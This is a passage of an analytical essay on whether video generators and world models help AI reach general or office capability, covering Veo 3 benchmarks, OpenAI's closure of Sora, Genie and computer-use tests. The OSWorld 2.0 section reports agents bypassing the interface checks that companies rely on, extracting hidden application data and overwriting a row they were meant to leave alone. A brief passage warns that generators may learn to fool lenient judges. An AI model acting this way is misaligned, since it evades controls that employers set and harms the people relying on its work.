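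In the visual analogies, Veo was shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 handled changes of colour and size. With reflections and rotations it scored below the one in three expected from guessing, usually because it turned the object about the wrong axis. Taking the most common answer out of ten lowered these scores further, as expected when a model makes the same mistake every time. In image editing, the sixth task, Veo 3 preserved fine detail well but tended to add camera movement or make people move. Performance on the seventh task, completing a symmetrical pattern, depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

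The best evidence for claim 1 is the improvement over Veo 2, which Google announced only five months before Veo 3. The paper doesn't report what changed between the two models, so more computation, better data or a different design could explain the improvement.

### How good is a score of 78%?

The maze result is a pass@10 score, the share of mazes that Veo 3 solved at least once in ten tries. Suppose that all the mazes are equally hard and that each try succeeds independently with probability p. Then

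pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10

If p is 0.14, this gives 1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 0.78. A model that fails six tries out of seven would therefore get Veo 3's score. (Veo 2's pass@10 happens to be 14% as well, which on the same assumptions means a single-try rate of about 1.5%.)

The assumption that all the mazes are equally difficult matters a lot. If Veo 3 solved 39 of the 50 mazes every time and the other 11 never, its single-try rate would also be 78%. If it solved each of the 39 exactly once in ten tries, the rate would be 7.8%. The pass@10 score alone is consistent with either rate, or any rate in between. Difficulty seems to vary. *Video Models Reason Early* (Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky, 2026) cites earlier work in which extra samples made maze solving only 10–20% more reliable, and notes that sampling stops helping on hard mazes. Wiedemer and colleagues saw no sign of a plateau within ten tries, but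 they tested a different model on different mazes.

Ten tries are reasonable when something can pick out the right one. A short program can check a maze solution, so even a model that succeeds on 14% of tries would be useful, since it would need about seven tries on average. A later study lists Veo 3.1 at $0.20 a second, so ten 8-second tries cost $16. That is a lot for a 5×5 maze, but the price could fall quickly. Work without an automatic check is harder because somebody has to watch ten videos and know which one is right.

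The paper also reports single-try results, which are lower or more erratic. The success rate on the mouse maze is 0.17. For symmetry, the team tried ten wordings of the same request on two sets of patterns, recognisable shapes and random coloured cells. The best wording, a plain request to reflect the pattern instantly about the central vertical axis, gave 48% on shapes and 68% on random patterns. The worst wordings gave 8% and 4%. These gaps of 40 and 64 points are as large as many of the differences between models that such tests are meant to measure.

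Wiedemer and colleagues infer that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo 3 can do, since a better prompt may exist. That is reasonable for ability, but a user could get worse results than the scores suggest, because other choices in the study raise them. Several results, including the symmetry figures and the 0.74 for colouring in objects, use the best frame in the video. Ten tries at 192 frames each give 1,920 chances to match the answer, and a user wouldn't know which frame to pick. Wiedemer and colleagues also report last-frame results, but these can understate Veo's ability, because it often keeps animating after finishing a task and spoils the solution.

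It is also uncertain how much of the problem-solving Veo did itself. In Google's service, a language model rewrites each prompt before it reaches the video generator. Wiedemer and colleagues say that the language model probably solved some tasks, such as the small Sudoku, which was solved correctly in 8 of 12 videos. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and found that it could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry patterns or a robot navigation task from the picture alone. This makes the maze result more convincing, but the test did not cover most of the other 62 tasks.

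### Two less favourable tests

A month later, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the same model and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, they judge video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own, though promising as a visual aid to other models. Their benchmark, MME-CoF, has 59 prompts in 12 categories, from geometry and counting to medical images. Each model made six videos per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded every video from 0 to 4 on five criteria, and the overall score is the average.

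OpenAI's Sora 2 had the highest average score, 1.72, and the preview version of Veo 3 averaged 1.45. Only one of the five criteria measures how well a model follows instructions, and no model scored above 0.59 on it. The others cover qualities such as a steady picture. An early version of the Chinese generator Kling scored 0.01 for following instructions but had the highest stability score of any model, 2.43. The averages therefore overrate models that produce good-looking videos that don't follow the instructions. They are also noisy, because no category has more than seven prompts.

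Guo and colleagues found that Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches but not a long one with many. It could fold a simple shape in one step but produced misaligned or self-intersecting solids when the task took several. Wiedemer and colleagues would not dispute much of this. The two papers differ mostly in their standard for success. Wiedemer and colleagues count an ability that shows up only some of the time, while Guo and colleagues require it to work on average.

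*VGI-Bench* (He, Wei and colleagues, August 2026) is the most informative test so far. It has 27 tasks, with 810 instances at three levels of difficulty. In one task, a toy car has to drive through a maze on a carpet. In another, plastic tiles have to fold into a solid. In a third, sunscreen and a rolled-up towel have to go into a bag, while an open parasol and a full glass of lemonade stay on the table. The starting images look like photographs because video generators learn mostly from realistic footage. When the team redrew some tasks as line drawings, the ranking of the models changed, and the open-source models were especially sensitive to the new style. The Veo 3 study used bare black-and-white mazes, so its results may understate what Veo could do.

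VGI-Bench scores the route as well as the result:

score = completeness × average over the rules of 1 / (x + 1)

Completeness is 0, 0.5 or 1, and x is the number of times the video breaks a given rule. Suppose the car reaches its goal but drives through a wall once, and the judge counts this against one of the five maze rules. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, so a car that cheated gets 90 out of 100. He and colleagues therefore also report a strict success rate, which counts only videos that finish the task and break no rule. The results, from one video per instance on half of the instances, were:

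| Model | Score out of 100 | Strict success |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 51.0 | 14.0% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 44.4 | 12.1% |
| Kling 3.0 | 44.0 | 9.5% |
| Sora 2 | 36.7 | 6.2% |
| Gen-4.5 | 36.6 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.7 | 35.7 | 7.9% |
| Veo 3.1 | 32.0 | 5.3% |
| Wan 2.2 | 21.6 | 2.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 19.1 | 1.0% |
| People | – | 97.1% |

The gap between 14% and 97% is real, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. The human participants, who were students with a computer science background, could draw a line on the picture or explain their answer aloud. They didn't have to produce a flawless video of it, which few of them could have done. Task selection also affects the scores. He and colleagues kept a task only if at least one leading model solved a sample of it and at least one failed, so the benchmark deliberately tests the limits of what models could do in 2026. Excluding tasks that every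 model fails raises the models' scores, while excluding those that every model solves lowers them.

Progress has been quick. Sora 2, the strongest 2025 model in the table, has a strict success rate of 6.2%, while ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, from 2026, reaches about 14%. Later models will probably score higher.

He and colleagues also gave the models prompts that spelled out the whole solution, which should help a great deal if the difficulty lies in working it out. Some models improved, but not by much, so part of the failure is in drawing a correct solution. That matters for a generator but might not matter for a system that only has to know the answer.

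Scoring methods can hide such errors. The grading instructions for *ViGoR-Bench*, another test from 2026, tell a judge to report the percentage of frames in which a maze path obeys the rules, and to assess progress and picture quality. A path that cut through a wall in 5 of 192 frames would score 97% on the first measure despite being wrong. Exact matching can be too strict. Newman and colleagues point out that many mazes have more than one solution, so comparing a video with a single reference path rejects some correct answers.

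### Chain of frames

Wiedemer and colleagues use the term "chain of frames" for the way a video model might reason by changing a scene a little from one frame to the next. The term is based on the chain of thought that a language model writes out. In a maze, the position of the red circle in each frame would be one step in the model's reasoning.

Their maze results suggest that working through a visual problem in a visual medium helped in at least some cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Veo 3 on small mazes when it received them as text, but fell behind on 9×9 mazes. It generally struggled with mazes given as images. Nano Banana, which draws the whole path in a single picture, matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes but failed completely on irregular ones.

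But the analogy with a chain of thought is loose. A language model generates one token at a time and can use its earlier steps as input, whereas a diffusion generator works on many frames at once, so it forms the beginning and end of the route together. If such a model reasons, much of the reasoning probably happens across denoising steps, where researchers can look for it.

He and colleagues decoded half-finished videos from four open-source models at several points during denoising. Between steps 10 and 20, about 25% of the videos switched from one wrong solution to another, and none went from wrong to right. Corrections never exceeded 1% in any interval of the process. From step 20 to step 40, 91% of the solutions did not change. Newman and colleagues also find that models settle on a route through a maze early. Language models trained to reason often backtrack after a mistake, whereas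 these video models mostly rendered a bad plan more sharply.

This helps explain why extra tries help video models so much. If a model can't repair a bad start, starting again from different noise may give it a better one.

Further training might change that. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model that has only been pretrained. In *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a small open video model with the kind of reinforcement learning that improved language models' reasoning. Mazes and puzzles suit this training well because software can check whether a path obeys the rules. It is harder to see how to check a video of someone folding laundry.

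### Laws of physics or similar cases

Claim 2 is more plausible if video models learn how the world works rather than only what it usually looks like. *How far is video generation from world model* (Bingyi Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training video models on simple simulated scenes in which motion follows exactly from the laws of mechanics. The models predicted motion almost perfectly when a new scene resembled the training data. They improved with scale at recombining familiar elements, but failed on scenes outside the training range, such as those with unfamiliar speeds. They imitated the closest training example instead of applying a law, matching examples by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

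The study used small models and toy scenes, so it doesn't show what a much larger model would learn from real footage. Saman Motamed and colleagues took up that question in 2025 with Physics-IQ, a test made from films of real experiments with solids, fluids, light, magnetism and heat. A model sees the start of an experiment and has to predict what happens next. They found that physical understanding was severely limited in all the models they tested, including Sora, and that how realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to how well it predicted the physics. Three of these researchers, including Geirhos, went on to write the more optimistic Veo 3 study, already knowing the earlier failures well.

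Veo 3 did better but was still inconsistent. Objects fell plausibly in half the videos, both on Earth and on the Moon. Glass spheres and mirrored balls distorted the room behind them correctly in nearly every video. But a drinking glass that fell to the floor didn't break and righted itself after landing, and a golf ball went into a vase whose neck was too narrow for it. Guo and colleagues similarly found that reflections mostly came out well, while friction and interlocking mechanical parts did not. Physics was Sora 2's best category in their test. It scored 2.13 out of 4 in physics, and Veo 3 scored 1.44.

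In one generated video from VGI-Bench, a laptop's lid tilts up but the cup lying on it doesn't move. Seedance 2.0 strictly succeeded on 19% of the object-handling tasks, compared with 99% for people. It scored even lower on rule-based puzzles and on keeping track of changes over time, so physics may not be the main obstacle. He et al. noticed that models often broke physical rules when the prompt set a demanding goal, as though showing the goal achieved mattered more than reaching it in a physically possible way. You would expect this if physical mistakes add little to the training loss.

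The same study contains a newer version of Kang's question. Another team had trained the open model Wan 2.2 further on a million examples of abstract visual puzzles. He and colleagues compared it with the original, and grouped their own tasks by how closely each resembled those puzzles:

| Resemblance to the extra training | Original Wan 2.2 | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Close | 15.3 | 55.8 |
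| Partial | 17.8 | 34.9 |
| None | 29.2 | 35.4 |

The extra training greatly improved scores on familiar kinds of task but only slightly improved them on unfamiliar kinds. With Wan 2.1, an older model, the same training slightly lowered the score on unfamiliar tasks, from 25.6 to 22.0. Some skill did transfer, since the puzzles were abstract drawings and the test images looked like photographs. A defender of claim 1 can reply that a million puzzles isn't much variety, and that language models also needed enormously varied training before they handled new tasks well. Nobody has run the experiment with training that varied.

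### Language models that look at images and video

Most office tasks require an AI to look at a chart, a web page or a recorded meeting and then write or click something. A language model that takes in images and video can do this without generating either, which makes it a more direct route to claim 3 than a video generator.

Such models have often been better at reasoning than at interpreting images. Gemini 2.5 Pro's trouble with mazes shown as pictures fits Khoja and Hiscott's finding that models scored much higher on Raven's matrices with a written description. *BabyVision*, a January 2026 test that He and colleagues drew on for their tasks, covers visual skills that people acquire before they have much language, such as telling similar shapes apart and following a line. Adults scored 94.1%, while the best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. Newer models have come out since, so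 the gap may well have narrowed.

The video benchmarks also test language models incidentally, because they use them as judges. He et al. measured how often several models agreed with human annotators about which of two videos was better. Gemini 3 Flash agreed 73% of the time, GPT-5-mini 64%, Qwen3.6-Plus 59% and Claude Haiku 4.5 48%. Guessing would give about 50%. The team chose models at a similar price, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest models available.

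Gemini's result also depended on how the software showed it the video. The software first gave it four frames a second, in short overlapping groups, and then eight a second wherever something looked suspicious. Its agreement fell to 70% without the second pass and to 68% without the short groups. The model can miss an event, such as a car passing through a wall, if it happens between two sampled frames.

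A smaller judge did much worse in an example from *Wan-R1* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for video models. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a perfect score to a maze video with obvious glitches, and wrote that there were none. It seems to have recognised a maze and something moving purposefully through it, and treated the rest of the video as correct. If developers train video generators to score well with a judge like this one, the generators may learn to make videos that look purposeful but are wrong.

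These judging errors also affect the VGI-Bench table. Agreement on pairs of videos is 73%, so the order of Kling 3.0 and MiniMax-H3, which are 0.4 points apart, means very little. The gap between every model and the human participants is far too large for judging errors to explain.

### From visual puzzles to general work

The evidence supports a modest version of claim 1. Training generators on large amounts of video produces some visual abilities that nobody trained for, and newer generators have more of them. It has not yet produced the reliability that made language models useful for so many things, and the tests don't show whether scale, further training or a different method will produce it.

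These results are much weaker evidence about claim 2. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in whether they learned from video, using tasks other than making video. Tong and colleagues came close, but they measured how well their models predicted text. A high score on VGI-Bench would show that a generator had learned a lot about space and motion, but not that this knowledge helps with other tasks or that a model couldn't learn it more easily from still images. The image model Nano Banana Pro succeeded 55% of the time on an easier version of 16 VGI-Bench tasks, which requires only a picture of the solution. This is not equivalent to showing a valid route to the solution, but many tasks need only the answer.

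The gap between these tests and a job is even larger. The videos last 5 to 10 seconds, the first frame contains nearly everything the model needs, and the prompt states the goal and the rules in full. He and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that take several minutes. An accounts clerk spends hours on a task, must find the relevant documents, and often has to ask somebody what the goal is.

The closest task to office work in these studies is in MME-CoF, where a few prompts require a click on a particular button. Veo 3 clicked in the wrong place and sometimes added new icons. That is a poor result for a video generator, but an agent working on a real computer doesn't have to draw the screen, because it sends the coordinates of a click and the computer displays the result.

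## What AI developers' choices show about whether video is needed

Controlled tests have not settled whether learning from video makes a system better at anything besides video, but developers have still had to decide whether to work on it. They have unpublished results and too few chips for every project, so a developer's decision to start or drop a video project is some evidence of what its researchers have seen. These decisions also depend on budgets, legal concerns and investors, and it is hard to tell how much each of these mattered. OpenAI is the most useful case because it invested heavily in video and then changed course.

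### OpenAI's bet on Sora

In 2024 Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles, two developers of OpenAI's video generator Sora, called it "the GPT-1 of video". GPT-1 was OpenAI's 2018 language model, basic research that eventually led to ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that the Sora team expected larger versions to learn complex physics and cause and effect, much as larger language models had learned to write coherently. The team also thought it had enough data and good enough methods to keep scaling towards AGI. It was therefore making both claim 1 and claim 2, and OpenAI had already seen how well scaling worked on text.

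When OpenAI announced Sora 2 in September 2025, it this time compared its video model to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It cited Sora 2's better physics. If a basketball player missed a shot, the ball now bounced off the backboard, whereas older generators might have moved it into the hoop to satisfy the prompt. OpenAI presented this as progress towards simulating the physical world. The comparison to GPT-3.5 was generous, given how rarely Sora 2 later succeeded on VGI-Bench.

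OpenAI also released Sora 2 in an app for making and sharing short clips. From then on Sora was both a research programme and a consumer product, so a good reason for closing the app might not be a reason to stop the research.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing its Sora app. Chief executive Sam Altman reportedly told staff the same day that the company would shut down every product using its video models and would not put video into ChatGPT. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says OpenAI wanted to concentrate on business and coding products before a possible share offering. Disney then dropped its plan to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI said it would close the app and website on 26 April, and the service that let other developers use the model on 24 September.

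However, OpenAI kept Sora as a research project on world models, with the long-term goal of "automating the physical economy", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026*. So its decision in March to stop selling video did not necessarily mean it had given up on learning from video.

### Brockman's two branches

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in April. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Kantrowitz asked him about the decision. Brockman said that researchers had long debated how far text models could go, and that OpenAI had settled the question: "it is going to go to AGI". He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree".

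OpenAI's GPT series handles text, speech and pictures with one kind of model, so an improvement to the shared design or training software benefits every product. Brockman says ChatGPT's speech interface and image generator belong to this family. He groups Sora with diffusion models and world models, which OpenAI has to develop separately. He says the company can't easily sustain both lines of development with limited computing power.

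Claim 1 therefore needs to be split into one claim about images and another about video. OpenAI has extended the method behind language models to images fairly literally, using the same core architecture with different data. It extended the method to video only loosely, because Sora was a different kind of model. Neither ChatGPT's ability to draw well nor the closure of Sora shows whether the GPT architecture can learn motion.

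The boundary between the branches can also move. OpenAI's image generators left token prediction for diffusion with DALL-E 2, and ChatGPT's is now back on the GPT architecture. Video might eventually make the same return journey. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 already generates its worlds one frame after another, using the earlier frames as input. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) describes this as the same mechanism that large language models use. (The resemblance may be partial. A model can produce frames in order and still use diffusion to draw each one.)

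Brockman gave weaker evidence for his larger claim that text leads to AGI. He described a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time, gave it to OpenAI's model and had a solution 12 hours later. This is impressive, but text models should do best on problems that can be stated and solved in writing, so it is little evidence of how they would do at work that involves seeing. The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* lists several prominent researchers who consider the question open. One is François Chollet, who defines intelligence as learning new skills efficiently and ranks current language models very low on that measure.

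Brockman also qualified his headline statement. When Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes". He described the choice as one of "sequencing and timing", and said the company lacked enough computing power even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. A company that thought video was essential to AGI, but that work on it could wait two years, might have made the same choice.

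### A film tool and a robotics team

In October 2026 The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported talks that could bring the model back. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) reports that a start-up making AI video for film-makers would get access to Sora, customise it and sell software based on it. OpenAI itself would not return to video. The start-up's founders include Peebles, the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. The two sides had not agreed whether the start-up would receive the model's parameters. OpenAI would receive shares in the new company, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), which adds that neither side had commented publicly.

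If the deal goes through, it will show that someone thinks film-makers will pay for Sora, but it will be very weak evidence about AGI. If anything, OpenAI would probably be more reluctant to give outsiders deep access to Sora if it still saw the model as the start of its route to general intelligence.

The next decision, OpenAI's breakup of its robotics team, is more informative. In November, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) reported that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers into its main research group, and its robot hardware and applications staff into a larger products division. OpenAI told Shao that its researchers had assumed at the start of the year that building on models such as Sora was the best way to make progress on robots, but had since found that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could be applied to robots directly. In April, Brockman had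 still named robotics as the purpose of the remaining Sora research.

This matters because video should help most in robotics. A robot has to anticipate how a cup will tip or a cloth will fold, and written text rarely describes such things in detail. If a general model can manage without a video generator in robotics, it is harder to argue that bookkeeping or legal drafting needs one. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly interpreted the move as a sign that OpenAI sees robotics as "no longer a special problem".

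There are good reasons for caution, though. The explanation came from a company spokesperson, and Shao reports surprising performance on "some robotic tasks" but gives no success rates. OpenAI's reported operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter also gave it a motive to cut costs. The company has changed course on robotics before, closing its first team years ago, partly for lack of robot data, and building a new one in 2024.

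Astra isn't a text-only model either. Shao describes the industry as betting on general models built for language, code and vision. So the reorganisation is evidence against the idea that robots need a model that generates video, but a model may still need to learn from images or video. Forecasters who expect text models to reach AGI and those who think AGI needs vision could both cite Astra as support.

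### Google DeepMind's bet on simulated worlds

Google DeepMind has made nearly the opposite choice. In *Genie 3*, the August 2025 announcement of its world model, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) called world models "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI", on the grounds that such models can supply an unlimited range of simulated environments for training agents.

In the original case for Sora, Brooks and Peebles hoped that a video model would come to understand the world by learning to generate it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter instead treat the world model as a place for another system to practise, and that system could be a language model. Claim 2 would then be true only in its weaker sense, because practice in simulated worlds might be one of several useful kinds of training.

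Genie 3 turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through at 24 frames a second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this is generally harder than generating a whole video at once, because each frame builds on earlier ones and small errors accumulate.

Google DeepMind tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent for three-dimensional virtual settings. SIMA was given a goal and sent movement commands, and Genie generated the consequences without being told the goal. This showed that an agent can act in a Genie world. The stepping-stone argument depends on whether agents improve by practising there and whether that improvement carries over to other environments. The announcement gives no figures on either for SIMA.

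Google DeepMind released Genie 4 to a small group of testers on 27 October 2026. It adds sound and spoken dialogue, and users can change the scene by typing while it runs. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying that understanding and simulating the world is "a crucial aspect of building AGI".

Genie 4 also works with Gemini, Google's family of language models, which the company presents as a kind of film director. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) describes the process:

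1. Gemini 3.8 Flash breaks an event into steps.
2. Genie generates the scene while Gemini watches.
3. Gemini checks whether each step has happened properly.
4. If the user intervenes or the scene changes, Gemini revises the plan.

SMARTmania's *Genie 4* reports a robotics experiment in which the larger Gemini 4 Argon and Genie simulated a humanoid robot playing draughts. Argon wrote the steps, and Genie received them as text captions.

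So a leading developer of world models gives much of the planning to a language model. This fits Brockman's view that the reasoning will come from language models, and Google's view that a reasoning model benefits from somewhere to try out its plans. The company expects progress from "hybrid world models", which combine code and language models with pixel-level simulation. Tejas Kulkarni, a research director at Google, described a future in which Gemini writes code and text and Genie simulates the result, according to Punto Informatico's *Genie 4 di Google porta suoni e fotorealismo nelle simulazioni*.

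Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, which The Indian Express calls double its predecessor's limit. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had claimed that Genie 3 stayed consistent for several minutes but had a visual memory of only one minute, so the doubling probably refers to memory. Objects can still drift or change, especially in long sessions or after several complicated edits. An agent could practise a short task in such a world, such as picking up a box, but not one that takes hours, such as running a warehouse.

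Another limit matters more for office work: Genie 4, like Genie 3, often produces readable text only if the prompt contains it. It therefore can't simulate a working spreadsheet or an inbox full of unfamiliar messages. An agent learning office work has little need for such simulations, because developers can let it practise on a real browser or a copy of the real software, where every click has the right effect.

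World models might help more with communication. Jack Parker-Holder sees their greatest potential in social intelligence, meaning an understanding of how people behave in unpredictable situations, according to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*. That would be useful in sales, management and much of customer support. But he expects it only after researchers have solved earlier problems, and his team said, "Compared to LLMs, we are in 2021". This may not mean that a breakthrough like ChatGPT, which appeared in 2022, is close. OpenAI stopped selling video two years after the similarly encouraging comparison with GPT-1.

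The TechRadar opinion piece *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* criticizes Google for bringing up AGI whenever it announces an impressive model, and argues that a convincing artificial world doesn't prove understanding. The Physics-IQ results support the second point.

### Other bets on video and world models

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, probably means what he says about world models. He designed simulation games in the 1990s, and Observer's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, a Real-Time Virtual World Model* (2025) reports that he called the work "very close to my heart" when Genie 3 came out. He thinks scaling up language models won't be enough for AGI without further breakthroughs. The Decoder recounts that, according to Kantrowitz, he has also said Google's image model Nano Banana felt particularly close to AGI. Brockman replied that OpenAI was still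 investing in image generation because it runs on the GPT architecture.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Google's *Project Genie* states that AGI requires systems that can "navigate the diversity of the real world", while OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. A world model is much closer to being necessary under Google's description, so the two companies could invest differently even if they agreed on every technical question.

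Elon Musk has long relied on video understanding at Tesla, which trains its driving software on footage from its cars. He has argued that cameras should be enough because people drive with their eyes. His AI company, xAI, also continued to develop video while OpenAI withdrew, according to The Information. Driving shows that a system can learn useful behaviour from video, but that behaviour is physical, so it is very weak evidence about whether an AI needs video for tasks such as preparing a tax return.

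Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports from a conference in July that he still considers large language models a dead end. The company plans to build on JEPA, his alternative to predicting pixels, for uses such as robots and vehicles. It raised $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* notes that investors valued it at $3.5 billion when it had no product or research results.

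LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, a vision-language model with 1.6 billion parameters, in December 2025. It matched the best 2-billion-parameter models at understanding images while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. This gain in efficiency is useful, but LeCun's argument would lead you to look for an ability that language models lack, and the result doesn't show one.

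Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project that gave vision researchers millions of labelled photographs, founded World Labs in 2024. Her goal is "spatial intelligence", the ability to perceive, generate and reason about three-dimensional space. The company's first commercial product, Marble, creates 3D worlds that users can download. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*.

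These companies use different methods, so their choices shouldn't be counted as support for a single one. Genie generates pixels, an approach LeCun rejects, and it doesn't use the explicit 3D scenes that Li's company builds. The "world model" label they share also attracts money. Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* reports that Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise funding.

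The investors' motives are mixed as well. Nvidia put money into both AMI Labs and World Labs, but it also sells chips for training language models, so it can gain whichever method succeeds. The analyst Patrick Moorhead called AMD's purchase "a talent and model-insight buy, not a revenue play" in Financial Express' *‘Godmother of AI’ is now AMD’s chief scientist*. AMD wants to know what its future chips will have to run, which is a reason to buy even if it doesn't believe that world models lead to AGI.

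### How much the decisions prove

A developer's decision is good evidence about whether video is needed only if the developer would probably have chosen differently had the facts about video been different. By this standard, OpenAI's closure of Sora is weak evidence. InfoCom's *Τέλος στο Sora και στη συνεργασία του ενός δισ* (2026) attributes the closure partly to enormous computing needs without matching revenue, and partly to copyright risks that could have put off investors before a share offering. These would be reasons to close a video app whether or not video leads to general intelligence. Giving up Disney's planned billion suggests that OpenAI badly wanted the computing power for other things, although Disney had not yet paid any of the money.

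Some made-up probabilities show how much this matters. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% belief that AGI needs a video generator. She thinks OpenAI would have closed Sora with probability 0.8 if it isn't needed, and 0.6 if it is, because the money was tight either way. After the closure, her belief should be

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

which is a small change. Now add the robotics decision. If she believes OpenAI's account, she might give the reorganisation a probability of 0.6 if a video generator isn't needed and only 0.2 if it is. Her belief then drops to 0.20. If she suspects that the company was mostly saving money, and raises the 0.2 to 0.45, it drops only to 0.36. So a good deal depends on how well Astra really controls robots, and OpenAI has given no figures.

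Google's continued work on video is also weaker evidence than it looks. The company already sells access to Genie through its most expensive AI subscription, and it sees other uses in games, film and robotics. It can also develop Gemini, Veo and Genie at the same time, so its work on video shows less about whether it thinks video is needed than it would if Google had to choose between video and language models.

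The companies' decisions are also not independent. Researchers move between them, the same investors fund several of them, and executives watch their rivals. OpenAI turned towards coding and business customers after Anthropic had succeeded with both. If three more developers dropped video next year, some of them might simply be copying OpenAI.

### Results that would favour each side

OpenAI could strengthen its case by publishing a comparison of two robot systems, one using Astra and the other using a model built on a video generator. Both would have the same robot data and a similar amount of computation, and both would do household tasks in unfamiliar homes. If Astra did as well or better, that would be strong evidence against the strict version of claim 2, at least for generating video. If the video-based system did clearly better, that would suggest OpenAI disbanded the team too early.

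Google DeepMind could run the test missing from Genie 3's announcement by training two copies of one Gemini agent with equal computation. One copy would practise in Genie worlds and the other only on text, code and real software. If the first copy were better at controlling robots, that would be evidence that world models help with physical work. To show that they help with the work in claim 3, the first copy would also have to be better at tasks such as interpreting a confusing chart or handling a difficult customer on a video call.

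LeCun's side needs to show a JEPA model that can plan or learn something that language models of similar cost can't. If OpenAI goes back to training large video models once a share offering has eased its shortage of money, the closure of Sora was probably about timing, as Brockman said. If it has plenty of computing power and still doesn't train video models, its researchers have probably concluded that they don't need video.

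## How well AI does computer and communication work

Developers' decisions about video rest on guesses about what AI will need later. Researchers can also check Claim 3 more directly by giving today's agents office tasks and freelance projects and counting how many they finish.

### Two ways to operate a computer

An agent can use a computer roughly as a person does. At each step, the model receives a screenshot and outputs an action, such as a click at given coordinates or text to type. It has to read the screenshot correctly and click within a few pixels of the target. Some set-ups also supply the accessibility tree that programs for blind users rely on, which is a written list of the buttons and fields on the screen.

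The other way is to work without looking at the screen. The agent runs commands, edits files, writes short programs, or requests data through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. To add up 200 expenses in a spreadsheet, an agent using screenshots has to scroll through the sheet and read every figure from a picture, while an agent using code can open the file as text and add the column. Weak vision can therefore hold agents back less in office work than vision tests suggest.

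*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 240 freelance projects, using either the command line or a graphical interface. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects (four) through the command line and 0.8% (two) through the graphical interface, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) later tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and files, while Opus 4.7 split most of its effort equally between those and the screen. GPT-5.5 wrote about 37,000 tokens per task and Opus 4.7 about 150,000. On average, the two got about equally far through the tasks, but Opus 4.7 fully completed 18.2% of them, compared with 13.0% for GPT-5.5.

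The code route goes wrong when the result depends on how the application itself works. In one task, GPT-5.5 had to add approved purchases to a workbook. It edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. An employer might well also object to the code route, because companies often put their checks in the visible interface. XLANG Lab found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed that interface in about a third of tasks, and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%.

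### OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0

The original OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks in real desktop software. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the procedure. The agent gets a written goal and a virtual machine in a fixed starting state. It sees the screen through screenshots and acts with the mouse and keyboard. A script then inspects the machine to check whether the agent succeeded.

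When OSWorld came out, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of a corrected edition and the top agent 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). But the typical OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

OSWorld 2.0, published in June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Agents work with desktop programs and with copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. The team accepted each task only after two people had completed it, so the human baseline mainly measures time. The tasks are realistic but not taken directly from offices. XLANG Lab's trained annotators wrote about 90% of them after learning each field from tutorials, documentation and practice with the software.

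In one task, the agent has to claim travel expenses through an old-fashioned web portal. It must:

- read a guide to find the right account codes;
- match receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank statement;
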